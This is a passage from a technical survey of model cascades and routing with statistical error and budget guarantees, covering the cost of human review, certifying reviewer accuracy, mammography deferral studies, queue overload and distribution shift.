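People handle a tenth of the queries but account for 80% of the cost. Doubling the large model's price would add 4,000 to the total cost, as much as sending 20 more queries to people. Making the large model free would lower the average cost per query only from 25 to 21.

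Because people cost much more than models, a model can lower the average cost even if it answers only a small share of the queries it receives. The large model does so if it answers more than 10/200, or 5%, of its queries, and here it answers 75%. The small model lowers the average cost too. Without it, the large model would answer 890 queries at its current threshold and pass 110 to people, at an average cost of 10 + 0.11 × 200 = 32. But that system would accept 34 wrong answers, compared with 42 for the full cascade, so part of the saving from the small model comes from accepting more errors.

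### The error formula

For a small model followed by a large model that answers everything it receives, Zellinger and Thomson write the total error rate as

e = (1 − d) · e₁ + d · e₂ + Cov(D, E₂) − Cov(D, E₁).

Here e₁ and e₂ are the small and large models' error rates on all queries, and d is the share of queries deferred. For each query, D is 1 if the cascade defers it, E₁ is 1 if the small model would get it wrong, and E₂ is 1 if the large model would; each is 0 otherwise. The covariance Cov(D, E₁) is the share of queries that are both deferred and wrong for the small model, minus d · e₁, the share expected if deferral were random.

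The first two terms give the error rate of a cascade that defers at random. The third term raises it when the deferred queries are hard for the large model too, and the last term lowers it when the cascade defers the small model's mistakes. The two covariances sum to −Cov(D, E₁ − E₂), so the cascade has a lower error rate than random deferral when it tends to defer the queries that gain most from the large model.

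In the running example without people, d is 40% and e₂ is 6%. The small model gets 18 of its 600 kept queries wrong. If it would also get 122 of the 400 deferred queries wrong, e₁ is 14%. Random deferral would then give an error rate of 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 6% = 10.8%. The small model's covariance, Cov(D, E₁), is 12.2% − 5.6% = 6.6%. The large model gets 48 deferred queries wrong, so its covariance is 4.8% − 2.4% = 2.4%. The cascade's error rate is 10.8% + 2.4% − 6.6% = 6.6%, slightly worse than the large model alone. Zellinger and Thomson treat the large model's covariance as negligible in practice and rank cascades by Cov(D, E₁) alone. In this example, that would overlook a covariance that cancels more than a third of the small model's 6.6-point benefit.

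The experiment used 500 of the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH, half for setting thresholds and half for testing. The large model was Qwen3 235B, and each small model estimated the chance that its answer was right. Llama 3.1 405B was worse than Llama 3.3 70B when used alone but made a better first stage, because its estimates identified its mistakes more reliably. Llama 3.1 405B also marked the answers. It had the reference answers, but its marking might still have been biased in its own favour.

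The researchers compare systems by putting a price on each mistake. In the running example, deferring 40% of 1,000 queries costs $10.78 at the Haiku and Opus prices above. That is $7.42 less than using Opus for all of them, but it causes six more mistakes. The cascade is therefore worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than about $1.24.

In the MATH experiment, when waiting time is ignored, Qwen3 alone did better than the cascades starting with Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 once a mistake cost more than about $0.10. The cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B did better than Qwen3 in most settings, even at $10,000 per mistake. At that price, one extra mistake in 250 questions adds $40 per question, while the model calls cost cents, so the ranking depends only on which system made fewer mistakes on a small test.

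### How many models to use

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found the best accuracy available at each budget by choosing models and thresholds from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks. At equal budgets, cascades of up to two models were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, depending on the benchmark and the deferral score. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve test accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. Overfitting from choosing among more combinations explains only part of this result, because a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget when Bouchard chose and tested on the same data.

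The explanation parallels the covariance formula. Averaged over all deferral rates, a two-model cascade's advantage over random deferral is

a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. AUROC₁ measures how well the small model's score separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score separates the large model's. With accuracies of 86% and 94%, an AUROC₁ of 0.8 and an AUROC₂ of 0.7, the advantage is 3.6 − 1.1 = 2.5 points. A score that mainly reflects how hard a query is for every model raises both terms, so a high AUROC₁ alone promises little.

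Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that had an AUROC of 0.9 for the current model. When the scores reflected only that model's correctness, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models. The real confidence scores had lower AUROCs, from 0.63 to 0.80. These results favour two model stages for an operator who needs a certificate, since each extra stage also takes more labelled data to certify.

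Bouchard shows that when a cascade has several thresholds, the best settings gain the same accuracy per unit of extra cost at each one. If one threshold gave a larger gain, the operator could defer more queries there and fewer elsewhere, improving accuracy without spending more.

### What a stricter target costs

Each further reduction in α usually costs more than the last. In the TruthfulQA experiment with Conformal Arbitrage, lowering α from 25% to 20% raised accuracy by 5.1 points for an extra $0.04 per 1,000 questions. Lowering it from 10% to 5% raised accuracy by 4.0 points for an extra $0.11, more than three times as much per point.

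The increase is far larger when people handle whatever the models decline. For the summaries that Jung and colleagues' judges declined, the last column shows what people would add to the average cost at 200 per declined case:

| Required agreement with people | Coverage | Added cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96% | 8 |
| 80% | 78% | 44 |
| 90% | 56% | 88 |
| 95% | 29% | 142 |

Conformal Cascade's cost can instead change abruptly. With the Llama models on MMLU, the cascade cost 2.86 per question at α = 10%, more than the 2.70 for the large model alone. At α = 5%, the final sets never missed the right answer, almost certainly because they contained every option. In that case, the small model would have answered no questions, and the cost would have been 3.70 per question. Accepting sets of up to three answers at α = 10% cut the cost to 1.34 but lowered accuracy by 5.3 points.

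### Certifying a budget

A spending limit is easier to guarantee than an error limit. Lowering the threshold of a two-stage cascade never increases the number of deferrals, and the lowest threshold defers nothing. The operator can therefore meet any average budget that covers the small model. But an error target may be impossible to meet at any threshold, as it was for many of the models in earlier sections.

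To keep the average cost at or below B, the operator needs a deferral rate of at most (B − c₁)/c₂. If c₁ = 1, c₂ = 10 and B = 3, the limit is 20%. The binomial test works as before, with deferrals in place of errors. At δ = 10% with 1,000 past queries, a threshold passes if it defers at most 183 of them. The test needs no labels, so an operator with a large log of past queries can set the limit precisely. If many queries have the same score, the deferral rate jumps as the threshold crosses that score, and the operator must either leave some budget unused or break ties at random.

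The delegation budgets in Calibrate-Then-Delegate, the retrieval cap in BalanceRAG, and a cap on the number of queries sent to people are all limits of this kind. Combining such a limit with an error limit can make the problem infeasible again. For example, if the error limit requires deferring at least 30% of queries and the budget allows only 20%, no threshold satisfies both.

### C3PO and the cost of a single query

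An average budget still allows some queries to be very expensive. Valkanas, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *C3PO*, instead limit the probability that a query costs more than a chosen amount C\*:

P(cost > C\*) ≤ α.

If three models cost 1, 10 and 50 and C\* is 20, a query that uses the first two models costs 11 and stays within C\*, while one that also uses the third costs 61 and exceeds it. Under the guarantee, at most a share α of queries reach the third model. At α = 5%, the average cost is at most 0.95 × 11 + 0.05 × 61 = 13.5.

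C3PO sets the thresholds without labels:

1. Run every model on a collection of queries and divide the results into a learning set and a calibration set.
2. List combinations of thresholds, with about ten levels for each model except the last.
3. For each combination, count how often the cascade's answer differs from the largest model's on the learning set.
4. Discard the combination if too many calibration queries cost more than C\*. With m such queries out of n, it passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.
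5. Deploy the remaining combination with the fewest disagreements.

Step 4 applies the conformal risk control rule to queries that exceed the spending limit instead of to accepted errors. The same exchangeability argument proves the guarantee for one combination of thresholds fixed in advance. However, C3PO checks up to 1,000 threshold combinations for a four-model cascade on the same calibration queries, and the theorem does not cover that search. Combinations that defer more tend to agree more with the largest model, so step 5 favours those closest to the spending limit, including any that passed by luck. An operator can avoid this by using the learning set to choose a sequence of combinations in which thresholds only rise, then using the calibration set to decide how far along the sequence to go. Raising thresholds never makes a query cheaper, so the proof for a single threshold applies.

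In 300 runs, covering 15 datasets, two sets of models, five spending limits and two values of α, the share of test queries over the spending limit exceeded α only once. This is better than the guarantee requires. A method that used its whole allowance would slightly exceed α in about half of the runs, so the share must have been well below α in most of them. Valkanas and colleagues acknowledge that C3PO can leave budget unused. Small calibration sets contribute to this, because with 50 queries and α = 5%, at most one may cost more than C\*.

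C3PO counts a wrong answer as a success if the largest model gives the same one, so it does not limit the error rate. The paper's bound on extra disagreements is loose, at 32 percentage points for three models, ten threshold levels and 150 learning queries. On 500 MATH problems, however, a cascade of four Llama models reached 62.5% accuracy at $0.0019 per question, while sampling the 405B model repeatedly and taking a vote reached 57% at $0.0053. A cascade designed to match its largest model's answers would not normally beat that model, but this one included Llama 3.3 70B, which Zellinger and Thomson found to be better than the 405B model on hard MATH problems.

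### Certified routing from the query alone

Unlike a cascade, a router doesn't call the small model on queries it sends to the large model. If it sends a share p of queries to the small model, and choosing a model costs almost nothing, its expected cost per query is p · c₁ + (1 − p) · c₂. This is below c₂ for any p above zero, so there is no break-even share.

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) presents such a router for predicting numbers. A small classifier, the gate, estimates from the input whether the cheap model is safe to use, meaning that its error exceeds the expensive model's by no more than a chosen tolerance. The router then uses separate calibration data to look for the lowest gate threshold at which an exact binomial upper bound on the share of unsafe inputs among those sent to the cheap model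 is at most α.

Whether this is possible depends on the share of safe inputs, π, and on how well the gate separates them. Before routing, the odds of an unsafe input are (1 − π)/π. The gate has to bring them down to α/(1 − α), so it must select safe inputs at a rate at least

(1 − π)(1 − α)/(πα)

times the rate at which it selects unsafe ones. With 16% of inputs safe and α = 20%, the required ratio is 21, and the gate in the experiments never reached it. With 82% safe, the required ratio is below 1, and sending everything to the cheap model would meet the target.

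The experiments used 35 datasets and six tolerances, with a decision tree as the small model and a random forest of 1,500 trees as the large one. The main alternative was a regression interval, which predicts how much worse the small model will be, adds a safety margin by conformal prediction, and uses the small model if the result is within the tolerance. The table shows the number of settings in which each method used the small model at all, and how many of these exceeded the target on test data.

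| Target α | Gate over target | Regression interval over target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 of 34 (21%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| 20% | 8 of 66 (12%) | 57 of 102 (56%) |
| 30% | 6 of 82 (7%) | 80 of 144 (56%) |

The regression interval fails because its guarantee holds on average over all inputs, while the router uses the cheap model only where the predicted loss is low. On those inputs, the prediction is often too low. A more flexible regression model raised the failure rate at α = 20% from 56% to 72%.

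The gate's 21% at α = 10% exceeds δ = 10%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the guarantee counts all 210 settings, including those in which the router never uses the cheap model. A more serious flaw is that the search starts at the loosest threshold and accepts the first one that passes, whereas valid fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure. For example, with a pure-noise gate, an unsafe rate just over 20%, α = 20% and 300 calibration inputs, the loosest threshold passes by luck about 8% of the time, and so does the threshold that keeps only the top 11 inputs. The chance that at least one of them passes is about 16%, already above δ, and the search also tries the thresholds in between.

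Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, applied the gate to Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4. GPT-4 cost 24.5 times as much per query. Both models are old, but the comparison shows how much a query alone reveals. A query counted as unsafe if Mixtral got it wrong and GPT-4 got it right, so the guarantee covers excess errors as a share of the queries sent to Mixtral. Uddin and Bauer use the same upward search and say the search relies on the unsafe rate falling as the threshold rises. That condition isn't enough, since the search fails in the noise example even though the unsafe rate there is the same at every threshold.

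| Benchmark | Target α | Sent to Mixtral | Unsafe among those sent | Unsafe if all were sent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30% | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35.4% | 35% |
| MMLU | 20% | 90.3% | 19.1% | 21.6% | 87% |

Both results met their targets on a single split of the data, but the targets were lenient. On MMLU, 17% of all queries were answered incorrectly by Mixtral when GPT-4 would have been right. The gate had an AUROC of 0.58 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MMLU, where 0.5 is chance. It ran before Mixtral answered, so it could not detect arithmetic slips or inconsistent answers.

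The price ratio between the large and small models determines whether the call a router saves makes up for choosing without seeing any answers. At a ratio of 2.7, a router that sends 68% of queries to the small model costs the same as a cascade whose small model answers 80%. At Mixtral and GPT-4's ratio of 24.5, the router would have to send 79% to match the cascade's cost, so it would need to choose queries almost as well as the cascade does.

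## People as the last stage

In the 1,000-query example, the models accept 42 wrong answers and people get 10 of their 100 queries wrong, for a total error rate of 5.2%. Stricter thresholds would reduce the models' errors but send more queries to people, giving them more chances to be wrong. To guarantee a limit on the total error rate, an operator needs to know how often people are wrong on the queries that reach them.

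### How accurate people have to be

Let a be the accepted-error rate, d the share of queries that people answer, and h their error rate on those queries. The total error rate is a + d · h, so a 5% target requires h to be at most (5% − a)/d. The table gives the lowest human accuracy that meets the target:

| Share sent to people | Models' accepted errors: 2% | 3% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
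| 10% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| 40% | 92.5% | 95% | 97.5% |

In the running example, a is 4.2% and d is 10%. People would therefore need to be right 92% of the time, but they are right only 90% of the time.

Stricter thresholds lower a and raise d. Suppose the operator sends people 50 more queries, 10 of which the large model would have got wrong. The total error rate falls to 4.8% if people get 6 of the 50 wrong, but rises to 5.4% if they get 12 wrong. Deferring more queries reduces errors only when people are more accurate than the model on those queries, which is hard to predict from their accuracy on an ordinary sample.

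### Certifying the human term

Measuring h requires cases with two labels. One label is the answer a reviewer gives at work, with the usual screen, information and time. The other is a reference answer from an independent source, such as a biopsy or a panel that hasn't seen the reviewer's answer.

The simplest option is to run the binomial test on the whole cascade, including the people. Once the thresholds are fixed, people only need to answer the queries that the models defer to them, about 100 of the 1,000 in the running example. If the operator is still choosing among thresholds, people must answer every query that any candidate threshold would defer to them.

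Alternatively, the operator can certify the models and the people separately. Suppose tests show that the models accept wrong answers on at most 3% of all queries and defer at most 10% to people. People may then be wrong on at most 20% of deferred cases. If the test of people has a failure probability of 5%, 14 double-labelled cases are enough if the reviewers get them all right, and 100 cases allow 13 mistakes. Reviewers with a true error rate of 10% would pass the larger test about 88% of the time. The failure probabilities of the three tests add up, but the operator only has to repeat the test of people when the team changes. The test cases should come from the whole team's normal shifts, since a test of the best reviewer certifies only that reviewer.

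Some methods count every expert answer as correct. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) bounds, with high probability, the share of final answers that differ from an expert's. When its cascade defers a query, the expert's answer becomes the final answer, so it can't count as an error. The guarantee therefore covers the accepted-error rate, and it covers the total error rate only if the experts are always right. If the cascade defers 30% of queries and experts get 10% of those wrong, their mistakes add three percentage points to the total error rate that the certified figure leaves out.

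Their routing rule does make good use of the expert. It applies two tests to each model, a knowledge test based on how much the model's answers vary under different conditions and a confidence test on the answer itself. A query that fails the small model's knowledge test goes to the larger model. A query that passes that test but fails the confidence test goes straight to the expert, on the theory that the question is ambiguous and needs a person to interpret it.

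### Putting a price on asking a person

*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* describes a cascade of a small base model, a large model and a human expert. It sets a price on human review but no limit on errors. An earlier workshop version, *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025), gives the details.

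After the base model answers, a verifier (the same model or the large one) judges whether the answer is correct. A regression fitted on 100 labelled examples converts the verifier's probability of "yes" into a confidence (the estimated chance that the answer is right) and an uncertainty (the likely error in that estimate). If the uncertainty is high, the query goes to the expert. Otherwise the cascade keeps the base model's answer when confidence is high and asks the large model when it is low. For the large model's answer, the cascade checks only the uncertainty, so an answer with an estimated 30% chance of being right could reach the user if the uncertainty in that estimate is low.

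The thresholds should minimise the system risk:

P(wrong machine answer) + λ_c · average computing cost + λ_a · P(asking the expert).

Fanconi and van der Schaar set λ_c to 0.00001 and λ_a to 0.1. They define computing cost as a model's size in billions of parameters multiplied by the sum of its input tokens and five times its output tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads 250 tokens and writes 200 therefore adds 0.1 to the risk, as much as asking the expert.

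Apart from the computing cost, this is the formula for the total error rate with λ_a in place of h. If experts are wrong on 10% of deferred cases, setting λ_a to 0.1 accounts for their mistakes but not their time. The sum also doesn't limit accepted errors or expert errors. With λ_a at 0.1 and computing cost ignored, a cascade that accepts errors on 2% of queries and defers 80% has the same risk, 0.10, as one that accepts errors on 8% and defers 20%.

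The system keeps adjusting its thresholds while in use. It replaces each hard threshold comparison with a smooth step, then uses gradient descent on batches of ten examples to lower the risk. It receives new labels only when it sends a query to the expert, so it gets no feedback on answers it returned itself. The calculation also treats confidence as the true probability of being right, so it underestimates the risk when the cascade is overconfident.

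The workshop version's formula for this step seems to be wrong. It starts from one minus the share of correct machine answers, which already counts each deferred query as an error, and then adds the 0.1 penalty for deferring. Each deferred query would then carry a penalty of 1.1, compared with 1 for a wrong answer, so the best policy would be never to ask a person. The code may well use the right formula.

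The experiments used multiple-choice questions from two school science sets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and two medical exam sets, MedQA and MedMCQA. The conference version added MMLU. The small and large models were Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Having the large model check the small one's answers gave 118% more accuracy per unit of extra cost on ARC-Easy than switching entirely to the large model, and 38% more on ARC-Challenge. On the medical sets, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Over 1,000 questions with online tuning, the cascade accumulated less risk than either model alone on every set except MedQA, where the gain was unclear. The answer key stood in for the expert, so h was zero.

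None of this certifies an error rate, because the thresholds keep changing and no test compares the errors with a limit. An operator who likes the resulting thresholds could freeze them and run the binomial test on new data.

### Choosing among several experts without training

Learning to defer, whose loss functions an earlier section covered, usually needs every expert to label the training set. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, replace the training with conformal prediction:

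1. Form a prediction set from an existing model's output.
2. If the set has one label, accept it.
3. If it has several, look up each expert's past cases in which both the true label and the expert's answer were in the set.
4. Send the query to the expert with the highest accuracy on those cases, which Bary and colleagues call segregativity.

Suppose the set for a picture is {cat, dog}. One expert is right on 95% of all pictures but only 85% of cats and dogs, while another is right on 88% of all pictures and 98% of cats and dogs, so the system sends the picture to the second expert. If the set is empty, the system sends the picture to the most accurate expert overall under one of the scoring methods and accepts the model's answer under the others.

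Step 3 can overrate an expert. If an expert calls half the cats "frog" and labels the rest correctly, the frog answers drop out of the calculation and the expert scores 100% on cats. The problem disappears if experts have to choose from the set. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. With 20 past cases per class, a two-label set leaves at most 40 cases, so an estimated accuracy of 90% has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

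The next table compares the method with the most accurate trained alternative for each of three image models. CIFAR10-H has everyday pictures with real human labels on the test images. HAM10000 has photographs of skin lesions, with nine simulated experts.

| Images and model | Trained deferral: accuracy | Sent to experts | Conformal method: accuracy | Sent to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-H, ResNet-18 | 99.6% | 100% | 99.2% | 49% |
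| CIFAR10-H, VGG-11 | 99.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 61% |
| CIFAR10-H, DenseNet-161 | 99.6% | 100% | 99.3% | 64% |
| HAM10000, ResNet-18 | 89.2% | 15% | 89.6% | 39% |
| HAM10000, VGG-11 | 90.2% | 12% | 90.0% | 37% |
| HAM10000, DenseNet-161 | 90.2% | 7% | 90.8% | 32% |

The conformal method used 1,500 labels per expert instead of 50,000 on CIFAR10-H, and 840 instead of 8,000 on HAM10000. On CIFAR10-H, trained deferral needed at least 11,400 labels per expert to be reliably more accurate than the conformal method.

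On the skin images, however, the conformal method sent experts about two to five times as many cases as the trained method. Bary and colleagues attribute this to the trained method's better classifier, which had 50 extra rounds of training. With nine experts, the conformal method needs about 64,000 fewer labels at the start but roughly 250 more expert answers per 1,000 images. If a label costs as much as an answer, the extra answers cancel out the saving after about 260,000 images.

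A fixed α would limit wrong single-label answers to a share α of all queries on average, as in Conformal Cascade. Bary and colleagues chose α for the highest accuracy on validation data, so it isn't an error limit here. The method also doesn't limit the experts' mistakes, and it assumes that an expert is equally good on every case of a given class, which may be far from true for deferred cases.

### What readers of mammograms get wrong

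Breast screening offers unusually good evidence on human error, because later biopsies show which women had cancer. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, an early deferral system for breast screening that appeared in Nature Medicine in 2023. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each AI score, and defers to the clinicians where they do better. It smooths these estimates because cancers are rare.

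The UK test set had 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity is the share of those 414 women that the system recalled for more tests, and specificity is the share of the others that it did not recall. CoDoC appears at two settings for each way of deferring.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
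| CoDoC, deferring to first reader | 72.6% or 64.4% | 91.8% or 96.5% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers with arbitration | 71.0% or 68.3% | 95.1% or 96.9% |

Even two readers with arbitration missed about a third of the cancers, although some of these may not have been visible at the time. The human answers came from old records, so the readers didn't know that a machine had declined the case. Deferral may also fail to help. In a test on tuberculosis, no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have significantly improved on two of the five commercial products.

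A single error rate is a poor target when one outcome is rare. In these figures, declaring every woman healthy would be wrong only 1.6% of the time. An operator should certify the rates of missed cancers and false alarms separately, and the test for missed cancers can use only the women who had cancer.

The newer studies come closer to a working last stage. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from a group of 50,000 women, following their normal procedure. Replacing the second reader with AI kept sensitivity and specificity within the study's 5% margin. The arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women it had correctly flagged, whose cancers appeared before or at the next screening.

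Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested four radiologists with two to five years of mammography experience. Without AI, the radiologists found 54.8% of cancers (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 83.6% of the other cases (specificity). With one case in five cancerous, that is an error rate of about 22%. If reviewers were that inaccurate on deferred cases, sending them 20% of queries would add 4.4 percentage points to the cascade's total error rate. The test also excluded cases that experts had first rated "probably benign", which a cascade might defer. One arrangement reversed the cascade by letting the AI decide the cases that the radiologist marked as uncertain. Across the arrangements with AI, the highest sensitivity was 83.9% and the highest specificity was 91.1%.

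A randomised trial can measure the whole workflow, including human mistakes. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Swedish trial of 80,033 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for ordinary double reading. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. These figures are good evidence for the whole system, but they don't show how accurate the radiologists were on the hard cases.

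### What the reviewer sees

People's accuracy also depends on what the system tells them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this with conservation data. People were significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred a case but were not shown its prediction. Simulations that combine previously recorded human answers with a deferral rule, as CoDoC's evaluation did, leave out any such effect.

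The effect can also be harmful. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made decisions that could involve several labels at once. Withholding the AI's doubtful predictions partly offset the harm from inaccurate advice. But clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained made significantly more false-negative errors, perhaps because some of them took the missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find. The two results come from different tasks, so they don't show which message is best, but both mean that an operator should measure h with the same message and screen that reviewers will use.

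In screening studies, readers often see the AI's findings only at the last stage. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's result, then saw the result in the consensus meeting. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers re-examined cases that the AI had flagged for recall but the ordinary readers had not, with the suspicious regions marked. Seeing the AI's findings lets the final readers check a specific claim, but their answer is no longer independent of the model's. A wrong mark could mislead them on the cases where the model is unreliable.

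### When the queue overflows

A review team can be overloaded even when the average deferral share is limited. If 1,000 independent queries arrive each day and the models defer 10%, the team receives an average of 100 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A team that can review 100 cases a day will get too many on nearly half of all days. If it can review 112, it will get too many about one day in ten.

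What happens to the error rates depends on what the operator does with the excess:

- If the cases wait, the guarantee still holds, but the answers come late.
- If reviewers hurry, the accepted-error rate stays the same and h rises. In the running example, an increase in h from 10% to 15% would raise the total error rate from 5.2% to 5.7%.
- If the cascade returns the model's answer after all, the certificate no longer applies. The large model would get 24 of the 100 deferred queries wrong. If people have time for only 60 of them, chosen at random, about 10 of the other 40 answers will be wrong. The accepted-error rate then rises from 4.2% to 5.2%, and the total to 5.8%.

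An operator can use calibration to prepare for busy periods. Since the guarantee from fixed-sequence testing covers all the certified thresholds at once, the cascade can run at a stricter threshold on quiet days and switch to the loosest when the queue grows. The guarantee holds only if busy days bring the same mix of queries. For example, an insurer whose queue fills up after a storm will also receive different claims.

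The reviewers at the last stage may be the scarcest. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) simulated replacing the second reader with AI for 115,973 women. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time still fell by 32%, counting each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, as the published totals imply. But some services don't allow all their readers to arbitrate. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière reviewed the research and likewise concluded that replacing the second reader may simply move the work to arbitration. They found that using AI to sort cases by risk, by contrast, consistently halves radiologists' workload.

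Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI silently at 12 London sites. At its initial threshold, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. In live use, many of those extra recalls would have gone to the arbitrators within days. The researchers noticed the problem and changed the threshold after about two weeks.

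### When people disagree about the right answer

So far, "wrong" has meant different from a reference answer, but that answer often comes from people too. If the reference is wrong on a share ρ of queries, then

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + ρ,

because a wrong answer either differs from the reference or matches a wrong reference. With ρ = 3%, a certified 5% guarantees only 8% against the truth. Bad labels can also make a good system fail. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a perfect cascade has a measured error rate of 6% and cannot meet a 5% target.

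In mammography, the AI's measured sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers the reference includes. When Kelly and colleagues counted all cancers found within 39 months, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first reader's was 43.7%. When they counted only cancers found at the original screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. The second reference leaves out every cancer the original screening missed, and would count the AI as wrong when it flagged an early cancer that the arbitrators dismissed.

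For matters of taste or judgement, there may be no later test, such as a biopsy, to confirm the right answer, so the usual reference is a majority vote. On the chatbot answers that Jung and colleagues' cascade declined to judge, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority. If a single reviewer with that agreement rate handled 30% of all cases, the disagreements would add about 5.6 points to the total error rate, which would exceed a 5% target even if the models made no mistakes.

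Even this is too optimistic, because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and three of them vote. On average, 79% of the voters side with their own majority, but a fourth person agrees with it only 61% of the time. An operator estimating how a new reviewer will do should therefore leave that reviewer's vote out of the majority used as the reference.

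Removing disputed cases from the calibration set improves the measured results, but the guarantee then covers only undisputed queries, and the operator can't tell in advance which new queries those are. The operator can instead keep every case and use one randomly chosen person's answer as its reference. The guarantee then limits how often users will get an answer that a random person would reject. No cascade or reviewer can reduce that rate below the minimum set by people's disagreement with each other.

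## How the guarantee fails in use, and how to keep checking it

The guarantee covers one fixed cascade, one source of queries and one way of marking answers. If any of these changes after launch, it no longer holds, usually without any visible error. Some systems never had the guarantee their operators claim, because the operators calibrated the wrong quantity.

### Calibrating on the wrong examples

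In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe a system with four models, from the small DistilBERT up to GPT-4-Turbo. A router picks the first model, and a query moves up to the next one if the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. To set each threshold, they take 500 labelled queries, discard those the model answered badly, and use roughly the 95th percentile of uncertainty among the rest. They claim that the model will then accept a bad answer on at most 5% of queries.

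The rule actually limits needless escalation. It sets the threshold using only good answers, so that about 95% of them fall below it and about 5% are escalated unnecessarily. Suppose a model gets 100 of the 500 queries wrong and its uncertainty is pure noise. The threshold accepts about 95 of those wrong answers, an accepted-error rate of 19%. A stricter α makes this worse, because α = 1% raises the threshold to the 99th percentile, which accepts about 99 of them. Conformal risk control at α = 5% would accept at most 24 wrong answers on the same 500 queries.

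If a model gets no more than 5% of its queries wrong, the claimed limit holds at any threshold. An operator can find this mistake by counting the wrong answers that pass the threshold on held-out data and checking whether the count falls when α is lowered.

Guo and colleagues ran the system for eight weeks in a company's customer-service division, on about 5,000 queries a day. It cost 58% less than using GPT-4-Turbo for everything, and they report a violation rate of 4.8%. Two senior agents audited 500 random responses and found 2.6% unacceptable and another 6.4% marginal. Under the previous system, 1.8% were unacceptable. The audit is too small to determine whether quality fell, because 2.6% is only 13 responses and the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 4.4%.

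The researchers also changed the benchmark queries without recalibrating:

| Change in the queries | Violation rate | Cost relative to GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Different mix of tasks | 5.4% | 19.2% |
| Harder queries | 6.8% | 21.4% |
| New domain | 8.1% | 24.8% |

Costs rose in every test because more queries went to expensive models, but the extra escalation did not keep violations under 5%.

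### When the queries change

Suppose a cascade accepts answers to 95% of easy queries and 70% of hard ones. Of all easy queries, 2% receive an accepted wrong answer, and of all hard queries, 12% do. The operator certified the cascade when 20% of queries were hard, and the share then doubles:

| | 20% hard | 40% hard |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted-error rate | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Coverage | 90% | 85% |
| Selective error rate | 4.4% | 7.1% |
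| Passed to people | 10% | 15% |

The cascade now misses a 5% target, although the models and thresholds have not changed. The selective error rate rises faster than the accepted-error rate because coverage falls.

The share of queries passed to people is a useful warning sign because measuring it requires no labels. With 1,000 queries a day, chance moves the share by about one percentage point, so a jump from 10% to 15% stands out within a day. But it gives no warning if the new queries concern a topic on which the models are confidently wrong.

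Chen and Li prove that, in general, the expected accepted-error rate after a shift is at most α plus the total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some kinds of query to others. Here 20 percentage points have moved, so the limit for α = 5% is 25%. The actual rate is 6%, so the limit is far too loose to guide an operator.

If the mix of easy and hard queries has changed but the error rate within each kind has not, reweighting works better. The operator counts each easy calibration query as 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 queries and each hard one as 0.4/0.2 = 2. The weighted error rate is then 6%, and the operator can choose a stricter threshold. With correct weights, a weighted form of conformal risk control still bounds the expected error rate.

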